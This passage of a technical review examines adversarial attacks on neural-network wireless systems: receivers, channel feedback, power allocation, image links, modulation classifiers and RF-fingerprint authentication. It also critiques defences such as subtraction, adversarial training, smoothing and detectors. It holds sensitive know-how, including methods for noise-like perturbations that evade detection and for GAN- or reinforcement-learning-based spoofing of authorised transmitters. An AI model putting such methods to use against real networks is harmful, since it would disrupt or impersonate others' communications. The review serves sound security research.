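At low power, the perturbations from the first loss depended heavily on the channel they were designed for. Those from the second remained effective, with a BLER of 0.63 on the NeuralReceiver and 0.29 on DeepRx at −8 dB. Overall, the two losses produced BLERs one to four orders of magnitude higher than equally strong noise or the standard attack did. Half the blocks failed on the NeuralReceiver at a PSR of −10 dB with the second loss, −5 dB with the first and −1.5 dB with Gaussian noise.

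The perturbations that transferred best put most of their power into the OFDM symbols that carry pilots, although the attacker did not know where those symbols were. Pilot positions do not depend on the channel, and an error in the channel estimate spoils the data symbols that rely on it, which would explain the transfer. Saini and colleagues' noise covers the whole signal, so the attack was not compared with noise aimed only at the pilots. If pilots occupied two of the 14 symbols, a jammer that sent noise only there could make it 8.5 dB stronger for the same total power. Some of the attack's advantage may therefore come from where its power goes, which a conventional jammer could copy.

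All the tests used the same noise level. Saini and colleagues argue that the attack must also work at lower SNR, where the decoder saturates less. That seems likely, but noise alone causes more errors there, so its advantage over jamming could be smaller.

Saini and colleagues apply the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, so they present their results as a weakness in the receiver model, not as an attack that could be carried out over the air.

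Neural receivers can also fail with no attacker present. In simulations without error correction, Soltani and colleagues trained DeepRx on a channel with a direct line of sight. It then made more bit errors than a conventional receiver on three channels without one. The same happened when they trained it at speeds up to 2 metres per second and tested it at 4 or more, or trained it on short echoes and tested it on long ones. Training on the harder conditions avoided the problem in each case. A jump in errors in the field could come from a change in the surroundings rather than an attack.

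### What a failed attack can establish

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful perturbation. Such tests can give only an upper limit on the power an attacker needs, which a better search may lower. If Saini and colleagues had stopped after the standard attacks, their results would have suggested that neural receivers with LDPC decoding resist adversarial signals almost as well as they resist noise.

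In their work on LDPC links, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on LLRs and also trained an agent by trial and error to choose which stretches of the signal to disturb. At an SNR of 12 dB, the agent needed about three times as much power as the LLR attack to ruin the image. A study that used only the agent would have made the LDPC link look about three times as robust as it did under the LLR attack.

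Some warning signs are easy to check. If extra steps don't improve an attack, its gradient is probably useless, and measuring the gradient at successive stages shows where it disappears. Researchers can also try an attack that doesn't use the gradient, such as Ho and colleagues' evolutionary search on autoencoder links. After adding a defence, they have to repeat the search, because an attack designed for the old network may miss the new one's weaknesses.

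### Channel feedback

Channel report compression is among the learned functions around the receiver that are closest to being standardized, and 3GPP had moved it to specification work by February 2026. A base station that sends and receives on different frequencies can't directly measure the channel to a phone, so it sends pilots that the phone uses to estimate the channel. A neural network on the phone then compresses the channel report, and a paired network at the base station rebuilds it.

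Early work attacked the compressed report. *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020) found that an attacker who knew the weights could have a destructive effect in simulation. But that system sent the report as analogue values, which interference can shift slightly. A digital system sends bits, protects them with error correction, and retransmits any that don't arrive intact. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues from the same year that found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the conditions it considered.

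Zhai and colleagues attack the pilots instead. The phone then estimates the wrong channel, but it compresses that estimate correctly and delivers it without bit errors, so a checksum can't detect the attack. In their simulation, the base station and the attacker each have 32 antennas, and the phone's report is 208 bits long. The attacker knows both networks and the pilots, but not the current channel from the base station to the phone. It knows only the statistics of its own channel to the phone, including the direction and phase of the direct path.

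To turn the report into bits, the encoder rounds its output to a few fixed levels. This also masks the gradient, because a rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Zhai and colleagues keep the rounding when they calculate the error, but replace its slope with an approximation when they calculate the gradient.

They measure damage as the squared error in the reported channel divided by the energy of the true channel. The table gives their results for an attacker who transmits 4 dB below the pilots' power and has a direct path ten times as strong as the reflections. The last column is the data rate per unit of bandwidth when the base station aims its beam using the report.

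| Interference | Error in the base station's report | Rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.83 dB | 3.290 |
| Gaussian noise | −10.31 dB | 3.277 |
| Noise steered towards the phone | −4.45 dB | 2.988 |
| Optimised perturbation | 0.84 dB | 2.429 |

An error above 0 dB means the report is worse than one of all zeros. The steered noise is the fairest baseline because its power at the phone was within about 0.1 dB of the optimised signal's. Roughly half of the 11 dB gap between plain noise and the optimised attack therefore comes from aiming the antennas, and the other half from the shape of the signal.

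Zhai and colleagues also optimised a perturbation to spoil only the phone's channel estimate. It damaged that estimate more than an attack designed for the whole chain did, but it damaged the base station's report less, at −1.82 dB compared with 0.62 dB. The compression network evidently removes some kinds of error and passes on others. An attack on this system therefore has to account for every stage up to the final output, whereas Saini and colleagues did best by measuring the loss before the decoder. The best place to measure the loss depends on which stages still pass on a useful gradient.

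Without a direct path, the attack largely failed. At the same power, the error was −8.59 dB, and the data rate fell only to 3.223. An attacker who knew the exact state of its own channel could still raise the error to 1.27 dB. A scattered channel therefore protects the phone only if the attacker cannot measure it. Zhai and colleagues varied the strength of the direct path, but acknowledge that this does not cover all uncertainty about the channel. They also assume that the attacker is synchronised with the pilots.

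Retraining the two feedback networks on disturbed pilots helped somewhat. Against the original attack with the strong direct path, the error fell from 0.84 to −3.55 dB, but a new attack designed for the retrained networks raised it to −2.31 dB. Across six conditions, retraining reduced the error under such new attacks by 2.40 to 3.79 dB. In the case shown in the table, the data rate rose only from 2.429 to 2.586, recovering less than a fifth of the loss caused by the attack.

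### Power allocation

A base station with many antennas serves several phones at once and has to divide its power among them. Calculating the best division is slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) describes attacks on published networks that do this using only the users' positions. The simulated area has four cells, each 250 metres across, with five users and a 100-antenna base station per cell. Each cell's network takes in the coordinates of all twenty users and outputs a power level for each of the cell's own five, totalling at most 500 milliwatts.

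The attacker shifts the reported positions slightly, in the direction that raises the total power fastest, and succeeds if the total exceeds the limit. Manoj and colleagues selected 500 test cases in which the total was within the limit before the attack. On the larger of two networks, shifting each user by 28 centimetres broke the limit in 85% of cases with one method of forming beams and 90% with another (the abstract gives a maximum of 86%). Random shifts of the same size broke it in 9% and 8%. The larger network was more accurate than the smaller one but easier to attack with repeated gradient steps.

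At 28 centimetres, shifts designed on the smaller network worked against the larger one in 25% of cases with the first beam method, compared with 9% for random shifts. With the second method, they did no better than random shifts. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to tailor the shift to each arrangement of users. Its universal perturbations succeeded in up to 60% of cases when the attacker knew the network's weights and 40% when the attacker didn't.

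For these attacks, the attacker has to change the positions the network receives, for example by spoofing satellite navigation near the users. The radio signal that carries the data is left undisturbed. Phone positioning is commonly off by several metres, so even without an attacker the network would need to tolerate errors larger than a 28-centimetre shift.

Counting every infeasible output as a success makes the attack look more serious than it is, because a base station can add up the five power values and scale them down if the total exceeds the limit. A division of power that stays within the limit but serves some users badly would be harder to notice, and the share of infeasible outputs does not include such cases.

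### Image links

DeepJSCC links send no bits that a conventional decoder could correct, so perturbing the received symbols directly changes the reconstructed image. Chi and colleagues credit Hu and colleagues with the first study of such perturbations and note that most later work has used numerical simulation. Chang and colleagues' tests with software-defined radios are an exception.

Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, simulate attacks at two points. One attacker alters the image before encoding, which requires access to the sender's data. The other transmits a waveform that reaches the receiver over its own fading channel. Their defended link uses two encoders, leaves out the parts of the signal most sensitive to attack, and uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the result step by step.

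When the attacker altered the images, the defended link's peak signal-to-noise ratio was up to 9.5 dB higher than that of an undefended link with the same number of channel uses. A classifier's accuracy on the received images was up to 38 percentage points higher. When the attacker altered the transmitted waveforms on a fading channel, the gain reached 10.8 dB, which cuts the squared error to about a twelfth. These are the largest gains, not typical ones, and some of the improvement may come from the defended link's more elaborate design rather than from removing the attack. Fallahreyhani and colleagues also assume that the attacker leaves the receiver's channel estimation alone, although the results on neural receivers and channel feedback suggest that the pilots are a good target.

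Unoptimised interference does less harm. *SecDiff* (2025) tests a DeepJSCC link under jamming at an SNR of 10 dB. At the strongest jamming level, the link with its defence reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.77 dB. This was 6.7% higher than without the defence, so the undefended link must have reached about 25 dB.

Zhang and colleagues found DeepJSCC robust, but this does not contradict these results, because they counted an attack as successful only when it lowered image quality to 15 dB. Even the largest loss in Chang and colleagues' tests, about 8 dB, would lower a 25 dB image only to 17 dB. Zhang and colleagues' factor of 14 also depends on how well their gradient attack searches. The DeepJSCC decoder they tested ends in a sigmoid, a function that flattens for large inputs as tanh does, so the link might withstand less under an attack with a better search.

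## Can the receiver detect or cancel the attacking signal?

An attacker who sends the same universal perturbation with every message gives the receiver many chances to measure it. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues simulated a receiver that measures this signal and subtracts it, which removed nearly all of the attack's effect. They then designed an attack that sends a different perturbation each time and makes it resemble ordinary noise. How well a receiver can resist this second attack depends on what the defender knows about it and whether the attacker knows about the defence.

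### Subtracting a fixed perturbation

The receiver measures the perturbation with pilots. On a channel without fading, a pilot x arrives as x + p + n, where p is the perturbation and n is the noise, so subtracting the known x leaves p + n. Because p stays the same from pilot to pilot while n varies, averaging over K pilots gives p plus an error with 1/K of the noise power. The receiver can then subtract this estimate from the data that follow. With ten pilots, the error raises the noise in the data by only 0.4 dB. Bahramali and colleagues averaged 10,000 pilots, far more than a constant perturbation requires.

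The perturbation's phase must also stay constant. If the attacker's oscillator drifts and p rotates through a full cycle during the pilots, p averages to zero and the receiver has nothing to subtract. The receiver would then have to estimate the perturbation's shape and its current phase separately.

The receiver can also use its estimate to retrain the decoder on perturbed signals. Bahramali and colleagues found that this was less effective than subtraction but still largely defeated the fixed perturbation.

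### A new perturbation for every message

Their own attack uses a generator G, which turns random numbers z into a perturbation G(z). For the 16-message autoencoder link, it has 14 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units. Each training step takes a batch of received signals y, draws a new z, and adjusts G to increase

Σ l(f(y + G(z)), f(y))

where f is the target network and l measures how far the attack moves its output. If G(z) exceeds the power limit, the attacker scales it down.

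A generator trained only in this way tends to produce nearly the same perturbation for every z, and a receiver that averages pilots can still cancel most of it. Bahramali and colleagues therefore add the distance between successive perturbations to the objective that G maximises. They also train a discriminator, a small network with 50 hidden units, to distinguish G's output from Gaussian noise, and add a term to G's objective, weighted by α, for fooling it. They rotate each perturbation by a random phase during training because an attacker would struggle to match its phase to the transmitter's.

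They simulated the attack on the autoencoder link, the eleven-modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked, and a network that recovers data from OFDM signals. Against undefended systems, the generator did more harm than a fixed perturbation on the autoencoder link and slightly more on the OFDM receiver, but had no advantage on the classifier. Generators trained on substitute networks were only slightly weaker on all three. The differences were larger when the receiver had a defence.

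| Target | Defence | Fixed perturbation | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder link, PSR −6 dB | Adversarial training | Mostly ineffective | Block error rate up by four orders of magnitude |
| Modulation classifier, SNR 10 dB | Subtraction | Accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 | Accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.23 |
| OFDM receiver, PSR −10 dB | Adversarial training | Negligible effect | Bit error rate up ninefold |

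### How good were the defenders?

The subtraction result depends on a fairly weak defence. The defender knows the architecture of the attacker's generator but not its weights, so it trains its own generator on the same data, produces a perturbation and subtracts it from the received signal. If the two perturbations are unrelated and equally strong, this doubles the interference power on average. Bahramali and colleagues found that the defence made matters worse. The receiver would do better with the defence switched off, so the fall to 0.23 partly measures harm that the defence itself caused.

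A simpler defender, which averages 10,000 pilots without knowing about the generator, weakened the attack until the distance term was added. With that term, the average no longer resembled any single perturbation closely enough to help.

A defender with an exact copy of the generator removed the attack's effect entirely. Bahramali and colleagues consider such a defender unlikely. The result is also puzzling because each perturbation depends on the attacker's random numbers z, and they don't explain how the defender would learn them. If the defender drew its own z and still cancelled the attack, the generator's perturbations must have been almost identical, which the distance term should prevent.

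A second antenna could cancel the attack without predicting it, but none of these defenders uses one. Suppose an attacker with one antenna reaches the receiver's two antennas over paths with gains g₁ and g₂. The perturbation p arrives as g₁p in the first received signal, y₁, and as g₂p in the second, y₂. The combination y₂ − (g₂/g₁)y₁ therefore removes it, whatever p is. The receiver needs only the ratio g₂/g₁, and Saini and colleagues suggest probing with pilots to estimate a jammer's channel. The method loses much of the wanted signal if the sender's paths have nearly the same ratio as the attacker's. It also fails if several attackers transmit from different places and the receiver has too few antennas to cancel them all.

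### Training on attacks

Adversarial training replaces the usual training goal with a contest:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training signal, δ is a perturbation within the power limit and L is the loss. For each batch, the defender searches for perturbations that harm the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. The defender has to repeat the search whenever the weights change, which makes training slow. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) used seven gradient steps per signal.

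They trained a convolutional classifier for 24 modulations and attacked it with a perturbation computed in 20 gradient steps. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the attacker adds the perturbation directly to its input. Accuracy is low even without an attack because the dataset includes signals far weaker than the noise.

| Training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
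| Ordinary | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| With attacks at −20 dB | 0.372 | 0.292 | 0.251 | 0.137 |
| With attacks at −15 dB | 0.324 | 0.304 | 0.278 | 0.214 |

Training with attacks at −20 dB lowers accuracy by 0.080 on clean signals and raises it by 0.200 under an attack of the same strength. It therefore improves average accuracy if attackers disturb more than about 29% of the signals. Training with stronger attacks made this classifier more robust, but it did not do this for a larger network.

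On an older dataset with eleven modulations, the retrained classifier could no longer distinguish 16-QAM from 64-QAM, even without an attack. Maroto and colleagues suspect that a perturbation 20 dB below the signal is strong enough to turn one into the other. This is plausible, because moving every 64-QAM symbol halfway to the nearest 16-QAM symbol takes a perturbation about 19 dB below the signal. If they are right, no classifier could resist the attack on this pair, and training only makes the network stop distinguishing them.

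Replacing neural classifiers with older methods doesn't seem to help. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) found that, with or without an attack, two neural classifiers were more accurate than one based on cumulants, which are hand-chosen signal statistics.

Adversarial training works best against the kinds of attack it includes. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* reports that ordinary adversarial training protected the autoencoder link against perturbations computed on the kind of decoder used in training, but failed against those computed on a different kind of network. It also raised the block error rate considerably when there was no attack.

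The proposed alternative trains the link against a generator that keeps learning. The generator receives the transmitted signal and learns to produce a perturbation that increases the decoder's loss, while the decoder learns to reduce its loss on both clean and perturbed signals. In simulation, the link kept its low error rate on clean signals and resisted both kinds of perturbation.

But the test attacks were all fixed perturbations of Sadeghi and Larsson's type, which a receiver could also have measured with pilots and subtracted. The white-box test used perturbations from one type of decoder against every system in the comparison, including a conventional link with no neural network. No attacker searched for a new weakness in the retrained decoder. Bahramali and colleagues' generator would be a harder test because it defeated ordinary adversarial training on a link of the same size.

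### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing does not depend on guessing the attack. The receiver makes many copies of a signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A short perturbation moves this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote much. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, give the length of perturbation up to which the answer cannot change:

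R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise added to each number has standard deviation σ. p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the winning class, p_B is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution.

The guarantee holds for any attack shorter than R, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence, but it requires a lot of noise. For a classifier that reads 128 IQ samples (256 numbers), with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 1.28σ, while the added noise has a typical length of 16σ. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations at least 22 dB weaker than the added noise. To cover a PSR of −20 dB, the receiver would have to add noise about 2 dB stronger than the signal and still classify 90% of the copies correctly. If p_A were 0.999 and p_B 0.001, the noise could be about 6 dB weaker than the signal.

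Smoothing reduces accuracy on clean signals, and an attacker with more power than the guarantee covers may still succeed. The receiver also has to run the classifier many times for each signal. If it classifies 20 noisy copies and the vote is 14 to 6, it should probably decline to answer, because 20 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this drawback with a low-pass filter. In the eleven-modulation dataset, most clean signals have their energy at low frequencies, while common gradient attacks spread theirs over a wider range. A classifier trained on filtered signals was on average about 20% more accurate under these attacks than one trained normally. The guarantee is unchanged if the filter comes after the added noise, but if it comes before, R is divided by the largest factor by which the filter can magnify a change in its input.

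The filter works better for some modulations than others. On BPSK signals, it weakened the perturbation by 3.8 dB and the signal by only 1.8 dB. On single-sideband AM, it weakened the perturbation by 3.0 dB and the signal by 9.8 dB, which helped the attacker. An attacker who knows about the filter can also keep the perturbation at low frequencies, as one of the attacks that Jiang and colleagues use for comparison already does with its own low-pass filter. The guarantee would still hold within R, but much of the filter's extra benefit would disappear.

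### Looking for traces of an attack

A receiver that detects an attack can discard the signal, ask for it again or switch to a more robust network, without accepting the drawbacks of robustness on every clean signal. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposed two statistical tests for detecting attacks on modulation classifiers. In the paper's scenario, the defender is a jammer that looks for BPSK signals to disrupt, and the "attacker" is a transmitter trying to hide from it.

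One test uses the peak-to-average power ratio, which depends on the modulation. Attenuation alone does not change this ratio, because it reduces peak and average power by the same factor. The other test uses the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which measures the classifier's uncertainty. Clean signals usually produced one probability close to 1, while attacked signals produced a wide range of values.

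Both use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two sets of numbers. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same source. With 50 signals per set, the power-ratio test gave p-values of 0.0004 or less for attacked BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, but 0.24 for 16-QAM, too high to indicate an attack. With 200 signals, the value for 16-QAM fell to 0.014. Small sets could also cause false alarms, since two sets of 50 clean BPSK signals gave a p-value of 0.0044.

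The entropy test separated attacked from clean signals more clearly. But both tests need dozens of signals of the same modulation, and the attacker in these experiments disturbed every signal in the set under test. Someone who attacked only occasionally would be harder to detect. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used only the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that isn't designed to evade either test. An attacker could instead search for a perturbation that preserves the power ratio, or one that makes the classifier confident in its wrong answer. Adesina and colleagues note that the entropy test's effectiveness also varies with the waveform and the channel.

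Defences can also interfere with one another. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) describes a classifier first trained to reconstruct its input, as a defence against attacks. The test on output probabilities gave much less confident results for this classifier, especially with 50 signals and higher-order modulations.

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to detect attacks on individual signals. The network passed about 97% of clean signals to the ordinary classifier. It caught nearly all projected gradient descent attacks at medium and high power, but fewer attacks by the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

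The detector sends the signals it flags to a second classifier. To build this classifier, Dong and colleagues estimate how much each of the 128 sample positions helps or harms correct classification under attack, remove the most harmful positions and retrain on attacked signals. At the highest perturbation level, this raised accuracy by about 25%, 51% and 34% under three gradient attacks. Most clean signals never reach the retrained classifier, so they avoid the loss of accuracy that Maroto and colleagues measured. But the attacks were designed only to cause classification errors. An attacker who knew the detector could add the detector's output to the loss and look for a perturbation that misleads both networks.

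### A signal that resembles noise

Bahramali and colleagues gave their attacker a detector to evade, called a discriminator. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it detects. On the autoencoder link at a PSR of −6 dB, the discriminator scored 0.99 when the generator was not trained to make its signal resemble noise. With α = 50, the score fell to 0.61 and the attack weakened only slightly. With α = 500, the score fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 they treat as random guessing, but the attack became much weaker.

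The discriminator had one advantage over a real receiver, because it received the perturbation alone, without a message or noise. But the test also favored the attacker, because the discriminator classified one perturbation of 14 numbers at a time, while a receiver can monitor a link for thousands of blocks. If a detector classified 55% of individual blocks correctly, with independent errors, a majority vote over 1,000 blocks would be correct 99.9% of the time.

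A Gaussian shape doesn't hide the attacker's power either. With an SNR of 8 dB and a PSR of −6 dB, the noise and perturbation together have 4.1 dB more power than the noise alone. A receiver that tracks its noise level could notice this increase, although it might not be able to tell the attack from ordinary interference.

### The "undetectable" attack of 2026

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a paper whose title calls attacks on autoencoder links "undetectable". They simulated a transmitter that sends four-bit messages in 16 symbols to four receivers, each with one antenna. Each of four attackers uses 16 antennas to aim a beam at one receiver. Some of each beam leaks to the other receivers, and they argue that the combined leakage could reveal the attack.

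To limit the leakage, they choose the attackers' powers to maximise the product, over all four receivers, of

γ = P·e / (I + σ²)

where P is the power of the attacker aiming at that receiver, e is the gain of its path, I is the leakage from the other attackers and σ² is the noise power. A neural network learns to predict the solution from the receivers' positions, which takes 0.44 seconds instead of 0.97.

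This formula limits leakage only relative to the direct attack. Raising all four powers by the same factor increases every γ because the noise stays the same, so the best solution always has at least one attacker transmitting at its maximum power. A receiver's antenna adds the direct attack and the leakage, and a detector that measures total power would respond to both.

A generator then produces the perturbations from random numbers and the attackers' channel states and beam directions. Like Chen and colleagues' generator, it is trained to mislead a discriminator. But its loss, as printed, rewards only resemblance to clean signals, so it doesn't account for why the perturbations would cause decoding errors.

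Jiang and colleagues support the claim that the attack is undetectable with plots of the received waveforms and with the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked signals. Of the six methods they compared, theirs gave the smallest distance. But when the noise is the same in both signals, this distance is the length of the interference vector at the receiver, so it measures power. A receiver could not calculate this distance because it never gets the clean version of an attacked signal. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often their discriminator recognised an attack, and they did not test a separate detector.

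The other measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the receiver decodes the wrong message and the predicted transmit powers stay within their limits. The method had the highest and least variable rate of the six. This rate measures the attack's harm rather than how hard it is to detect. Decoding failures are themselves a warning sign, since practical links usually have checksums that reveal them.

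Tests with parts of the method removed suggest a trade-off between harm and distance. The generator alone produced a smaller distance than the full method but succeeded less often. Power control without the generator succeeded more often than the generator alone, but at a larger distance.

The generator took 0.57 seconds on average, compared with 26 minutes for a fast gradient attack that searches for its step size. In the simulation, however, the channels change independently with every symbol, so past measurements would not help a real attacker predict them. Jiang and colleagues describe their well-informed attacker as a worst case, which is reasonable for measuring possible damage, but they give the receiver no comparable means of detection.

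### What a fair test requires

To test a defence, researchers have to hold it fixed and let the attacker, with full knowledge of it, search for a new attack. The search has to include every filter and detector, average over any random noise the receiver adds, and avoid the masked gradients that can make a weak receiver look robust. When Zhai and colleagues searched again after retraining their channel-feedback networks, the defence helped less than it had against the old attack.

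A test of whether an attack can hide or resist removal has to let the defender respond after the generator is final. The defender should train a new detector on the generator's signals as they arrive at the receiver, mixed with messages, noise and fading. It should also be able to use everything a real receiver has, including a long record of past signals, the error rate and any additional antennas. If it tries to subtract the perturbation, it should be free to stop when subtraction makes reception worse. Bahramali and colleagues instead trained their discriminator alongside the generator, so the generator may have adapted to that discriminator's particular weaknesses.

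The result also needs a false-alarm rate measured on clean signals, over channels that change in ordinary ways. If one signal in a thousand is an attack, even a 3% false-alarm rate means that about 97% of the detector's alarms will be false, assuming it catches every attack.

The natural comparison for a hidden attack is a Gaussian jammer that causes the same block error rate, rather than one with the same power. An optimised perturbation needs less power to do the same damage, so it should raise the receiver's noise level less. Measuring how long a detector takes to flag each one would show how much the optimisation helps to hide the attack. Neither Bahramali and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues made that comparison.

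## Can an attacker imitate a legitimate transmitter?

An imitator transmits a complete signal and tries to make the receiver attribute it to a legitimate device, whereas the attacks described so far add something to a signal that a legitimate device has sent. If a neural network decides which senders to trust, the imitator has to reproduce the signal features that the network responds to. Researchers have done this in simulations since 2019. In July 2026, one team did it with real Bluetooth transmissions and no access to the receiver or its neural network.

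### What the receiver measures

Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric (2020), in *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack*, write the received signal as f_R(f_C(f_T(x))), where x is the intended waveform and f_T, f_C and f_R are the distortions from the transmitter hardware, the channel and the receiver hardware. The receiver distorts every signal in the same way, so only the waveform, the transmitter and the channel can distinguish senders.

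*Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) distinguishes authentication by hardware defects from authentication by channel. Channel authentication works only if devices and their surroundings change slowly. A neural network trained on raw samples does not separate hardware effects from channel effects, so if a device stayed on one desk while engineers recorded it, the network may have learned the radio path from that desk.

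The same mixture appears in the simulation by Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*. A legitimate transmitter T sends eight bits as four QPSK symbols, and the receiver R takes 100 samples of each. For a symbol with a phase of π/4, sample k is

g · P · e^(j(π/4 + θ_T + θ_TR + kπ/50))

P is the transmit power, g the channel's gain, θ_T a phase shift from T's hardware and θ_TR a phase shift from the channel. In this model, only θ_T reflects the hardware, and it is always added to θ_TR, so R cannot separate the two. Shi and colleagues don't state how often the channel changes. If its phase were random for every signal, it would hide θ_T completely, and the network would have to rely on signal strength or the waveform. If the channel stayed fixed, the network could learn to recognize the path as easily as the device.

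### Random signals, replay and learned imitation

The simplest attacker sends random signals at T's power. R accepted 7.86% of these as coming from T, and it wrongly rejected 7.34% of T's own signals.

In a replay attack, the attacker records T's signal, amplifies it and sends it again. The copy keeps the data and T's phase shift θ_T, but adds the phase shifts of the attacker's hardware and of the paths from T to the attacker and from the attacker to R. R accepted 36.2% of replayed signals.

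*FID* (2019) points out that replay is easier if the receiver always examines the same part of a packet, such as the preamble, because an attacker can record and resend just that part. Better equipment also helps the attacker. *Physical Layer Identification based on Spatial-temporal Beam Features* (2019) describes earlier experiments on Wi-Fi devices in which high-end waveform generators reproduced simple features such as frequency offset. In Restuccia and colleagues' testbed, replay with ordinary radios did little better than chance.

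Learned imitation needs a pair of attackers, a transmitter and a receiver. Shi and colleagues train them as a GAN whose generator and discriminator are in different places:

1. The adversary receiver records 500 signals from T and 500 from the adversary transmitter, which flags its own transmissions so that its partner knows the true source.
2. The adversary receiver trains a discriminator to tell the two sources apart.
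3. It classifies further signals from its partner and returns each decision as a single bit.
4. The adversary transmitter adjusts a generator, which turns 100 random numbers into 400 signal samples, so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.
5. They repeat this until both networks' losses level off, which took 478 rounds. The transmitter then sends the generator's signals to R.

If D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that signal x came from T, and G(z) is the signal generated from random numbers z, the discriminator tries to lower the average of

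−log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z)))

while the generator tries to raise D(G(z)). (The formula in both of their papers has one sign reversed.) The generated signals cross a channel before the discriminator classifies them, so the generator learns to send something that looks right on arrival. It does not need to know T's modulation, hardware or channel. R accepted 76.2% of the generated signals.

A generator normally learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator, but a one-bit answer contains no gradient. Shi and colleagues do not explain how the transmitter trains the generator without one. R's network had learned only to distinguish T's signals from random ones, so it had not processed replayed or generated signals before the attack. Because the generator starts from random numbers, nothing in its training makes the signal carry a message of the attacker's choice.

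R also bases each decision on only four symbols. Given 100 signals from each source, it would accept about 93 from T and 76 from the generator. If the errors were independent, a receiver that set a threshold between those counts would seldom confuse the two.

### Antennas and positions

The longer version, *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2020), also covers multiple antennas. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when T had one antenna.

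| Antennas at R | Replay, 1 attacker antenna | GAN, 1 attacker antenna | GAN, 2 attacker antennas | GAN, 4 attacker antennas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2% | 76.2% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 64.8% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 62.0% | 72.0% | 81.2% |

An attacker with more antennas has more ways to shape the signal that reaches R. Adding antennas at R helps the defender by providing more copies of the signal to compare, but most of the benefit comes from the second antenna. Adding antennas at T helps the attacker, because T's signals become more varied and R's network becomes less accurate. With four antennas at T and one everywhere else, replay succeeded 69.4% of the time and the GAN 95.4%.

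In the basic layout, R is ten units from T, and the adversary receiver is 0.1 units from R. Shi and colleagues place it there so that both receive similar signals, and a signal that misleads one should also mislead the other. When they moved it up to ten units away, success ranged from 60.6% to 97.8% and did not fall steadily with distance. At least one distant position worked better than the one beside R. Real reflections would make closeness harder to exploit, because where signals arrive from many directions, fading can be largely unrelated at antennas half a wavelength apart, or about 6 centimetres at 2.4 GHz.

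The adversary transmitter's success also depended on its position. It succeeded 98.6% of the time from five units away from T, but only 54.6% from twenty. Part of this drop is probably due to a lack of power. The attacker is not allowed to exceed T's transmit power, and its signal reaches R on average about 1 dB weaker than T's from the nearer position and 7 dB weaker from the farther one.

Moving the transmitter by one unit after training cut success from 76.2% to 65.2%. Moving it by five units cut success to 61.0%, compared with 75.6% for a generator trained at the new position. Shi and colleagues simulated all these channels. They also ran the trained networks on real processors, where the generator needed as little as 9 microseconds per signal, but this test measured only computing time.

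### Learning from the target's own answers

An attacker may not need its own receiver if the target reveals its decisions. Karunaratne and colleagues give the attacker only the authenticator's accept or reject decisions and the modulation and pulse shape that authorised devices use. They avoid the gradient problem by training the attacker's network with reinforcement learning. The network randomly changes each sample of the attacker's signal, within a limit, and changes that lead to acceptance become more likely in later attempts.

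In simulation with ten authorised transmitters and a distortion limit of 20%, the receiver accepted nearly all of the attacker's signals at an SNR of 20 dB or more. Before the attacker trained, the receiver accepted almost none of them on a channel with only noise. Karunaratne and colleagues then tested the attack over the air with eight inexpensive software-defined radios: six authorised transmitters, one attacker and one receiver. With enough distortion allowed, it again succeeded more than 90% of the time.

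One simulated attack needed answers to about 25,600 attempts. Karunaratne and colleagues suggest spreading the attempts over 24 hours, or one every 3.4 seconds, to reduce suspicion. They also assume the attacker is close enough to the authorised devices for its channel to vary in the same way as theirs.

The attacker's signals were tested on other authenticators trained to recognise the same devices, to find out whether it had learned a real device's fingerprint. Signals trained against one network succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against another with the same design, but only 22% to 89% of the time against different designs. A true copy of a fingerprint should have worked about equally well against all of them. The attacker had instead found signals that exploit one kind of network, and it could pass as an authorised device without resembling any particular one.

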